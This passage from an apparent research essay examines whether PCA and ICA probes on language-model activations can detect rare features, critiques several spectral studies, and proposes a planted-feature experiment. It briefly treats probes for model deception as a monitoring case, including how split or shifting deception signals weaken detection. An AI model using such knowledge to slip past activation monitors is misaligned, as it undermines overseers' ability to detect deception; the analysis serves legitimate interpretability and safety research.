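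In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted ICA to a million activations per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Activations looked nearly Gaussian along random directions, less so along directions learned by sparse autoencoders, and least Gaussian along ICA directions. Annotators inspected 150 randomly chosen ICA components and could describe 142, with high confidence for 127. The descriptions included single words, scientific citations and the language of video games.

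Liu and Han also compared ICA with PCA on eight probing datasets. For each concept, they ranked the components by how differently positive and negative examples scored on them, and trained a probe on the highest-ranked few. ICA was consistently more accurate than PCA in all three models, even though selecting components by label gave PCA a better chance than selecting them by variance would have. Where ICA kept the full number of dimensions, though, a linear probe on all of its components would use the same information as one on all the principal components, so ICA's advantage is that it concentrates a concept in a few coordinates.

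Rare behaviours are a harder test than these datasets, partly because high kurtosis easily arises by chance in a high-dimensional space. In pure Gaussian noise, a direction that points at one of the n activations has an excess kurtosis of about p²/n, which is 17 for a million activations of width 4,096. A search for kurtosis alone would select that direction over the feature. Liu and Han used a measure that gives single extreme values much less weight, but ICA would still have to distinguish the feature from a great many chance patterns.

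They also found that components with higher kurtosis tend to depend on less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Those with the highest kurtosis tend to respond to a single word or short phrase. ICA may therefore be better at finding rare words than rare intentions.

ICA did not always converge at full width. Dividing activations by their length increased the number of GPT-2 layers that met the strict convergence standard from 2 to 8 out of 12. For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components until the fit succeeded. This reduction normally keeps the leading principal components, so it can reintroduce omission error before ICA runs.

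### Features that need more than one direction

A spike is a single direction, but some features need at least two. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points in order around a circle. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another. A circle splits its variance equally between two dimensions, so each spike is half as strong as a single spike with the same total variance. PCA therefore needs four times as many activations to reach the threshold.

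Other features may change direction from one context to another. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions. They fitted the regions to 100 million activations, giving each its own centre and ten-dimensional subspace. Some regions corresponded to a single word and others to broad themes such as films or emotions, and a concept often covered several neighbouring regions. In most of their tests, moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model better than using a sparse-autoencoder feature.

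If deception shifts activations in four unrelated directions, each in a quarter of cases, then each direction has a quarter of the prevalence, and PCA needs about 16 times as many activations to detect it. A linear probe trained on the full activations would also do worse. With a shift of three noise standard deviations, the best single direction would capture a shift of only 1.5 in each case, and the AUROC would be 0.86, compared with 0.98 if all cases shared one direction. Keeping more components would not raise the AUROC above 0.86, but training a separate probe for each kind of situation might.

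### Different text in training and in use

The theorems assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the data used to compute the components. In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) give evidence that the activation spectrum changes with the text. They trained a small recurrent classifier on summaries of the spectrum over short windows of tokens. For LLaMa-7B, it distinguished legal questions from general web questions with an AUROC of 0.92.

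Even a preprocessing choice can change the leading component. Delisle and Tan found that the first component of Gemma-2-2B's activations explained 77% of the variance when each text began with the usual start token, and 9% when they left that token out. Components from one pipeline may therefore fit activations from another poorly.

Truncation can be an advantage here because a full-width probe puts large weights on low-variance directions and performs worse if those directions vary more in use. If a feature shifts one component by 0.3 and that component's variance is 0.01 in training, a probe on it has an AUROC of 0.98. If the variance rises to 0.25 on new text, the AUROC drops to 0.66. A top-k probe that discarded this component would not be affected, but it would also never have had the component's signal. Keeping high-variance components does not guarantee transfer either, as the deception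 probes trained on role-playing scenarios showed.

### Studies that fit random-matrix models to activations

Several papers apply the spiked model to activations, but most assume that it fits. Ettori and colleagues reason that layer normalisation and standard training methods make the coordinates nearly uncorrelated, so the eigenvalues approximately follow the distribution expected from uniform noise. But layer normalisation rescales each activation across its own coordinates, and the power-law spectra show that this does not equalise the variance of different directions.

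They also give the detection threshold as θ > 1 + √γ, in units of the noise variance, where the correct condition is θ > √γ. The extra 1 is the noise variance, which is part of the spike's total variance but not of θ. For a window of 30 tokens and a width of 4,096, the two thresholds are 12.7 and 11.7, so the error hardly matters. It matters much more for 2 million activations, where they are 1.05 and 0.045. None of this invalidates their hallucination detector, which had an AUROC of 0.89 on LLaMa-7B, because the classifier learned from labelled examples how the spectra differ.

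Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, uses the same theory to compress networks. The method estimates where the noise eigenvalues end and keeps only the eigenvectors above that point. It made BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, 81% smaller, and average accuracy rose by 1.8%. However, the initial estimate of the noise variance is a quantile of the observed eigenvalues, and Ettori tunes the quantile, so the theory alone does not determine how many components to keep. The method also retrains the network after each reduction, which lets it relearn what it lost in the remaining dimensions, so the good accuracy is weak evidence that the discarded directions contained only noise. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) describes the outlying eigenvalues as carriers of causal information. They may well be, but Salfati's experiment suggests that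 the other eigenvalues matter too, since GPT-2's perplexity tripled when it lost the last 0.1% of the variance.

Seddik compared the theory with the spectrum of GPT-2's token embeddings. Between 10 and 30 eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest, which closely matched the theoretical curve. But Seddik computed that curve from a covariance estimated on the same embeddings. With 65 tokens per dimension, the sample covariance is already close to the population covariance, so a good match was almost inevitable. A real test would check whether the remaining eigenvalues all lie between 0.77 and 1.26 times the noise variance, as they should if the noise is uniform. Seddik's fit allowed the noise to vary by direction, so it does not support the uniform noise that the threshold formulas assume.

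### Which results carry over

Omission by rank still applies to real activations. It depends only on the population covariance, so it does not require uniform noise, independent tokens or Gaussian data, and it holds for any n. Whatever the noise looks like, a feature with prevalence π that adds a fixed shift, unrelated to the rest of the activation, also adds variance in proportion to π(1 − π).

The theory's numerical thresholds do not carry over to activations. A figure such as 516,000 activations could be far too high for a feature that lasts through a long response, or meaningless for one that ranks 1,000th however many are collected. Such thresholds are useful for comparing features under the same assumptions, but not for deciding how much text to collect.

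### Measuring the threshold with a planted feature

A researcher could measure the threshold directly by adding an artificial feature to real activations. No published study appears to have done this for activation-PCA probes. The test needs no labels from annotators and could work as follows.

1. Collect several million activations from one layer, with one token per document. Leave out first positions and special tokens, divide each activation by its length, and set some documents aside for testing.
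2. Choose a direction u and add a fixed shift along it to a random share π of the activations. Try random directions, directions of low variance, and directions that probes have found for known features.
3. Compute the principal components from n activations. Record how much of u lies in the top k, and compare the AUROC of a top-k probe with those of ridge regression and difference of means, using the same labelled examples for all three.
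4. Repeat for prevalences from 50% down to 0.1%, several shift sizes, values of n from 1,000 to 2 million, and values of k from 10 to 1,000.
5. Repeat with many tokens per document, planting the feature sometimes in single tokens and sometimes in whole documents.

An especially clear test of the competing predictions would be to plant a feature along a random direction in 1% of 2 million activations of width 4,096, with a shift of three standard deviations as measured along that direction. If noise is effectively uniform, the leading component should have a squared overlap of about 0.73 with the feature. If the spectrum falls steadily, the top 100 components together should hold only about 2.4% of the feature's squared length, no more than 100 random directions would. With α = 1.2, the feature would enter the top 100 components only at a shift of about 16 standard deviations.

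An artificial shift is cleaner than any feature a model produces, so the researcher should repeat the test with a natural feature that has plenty of labelled examples, such as refusals. The researcher would mix refusals into ordinary text at rates from 50% down to 0.1% and recompute the components at each rate. The labelled examples for the regression would stay the same, so any change in AUROC would come from the components. If the top-k probe gets worse as refusals become rarer, and the new components are still estimated accurately, the cause is that the top k components leave out the refusal feature.

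Even this version would use a feature that was common in training. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a behaviour that was rare in training might also produce a smaller shift. Measuring that effect would require training models on data in which the behaviour occurs at different rates.
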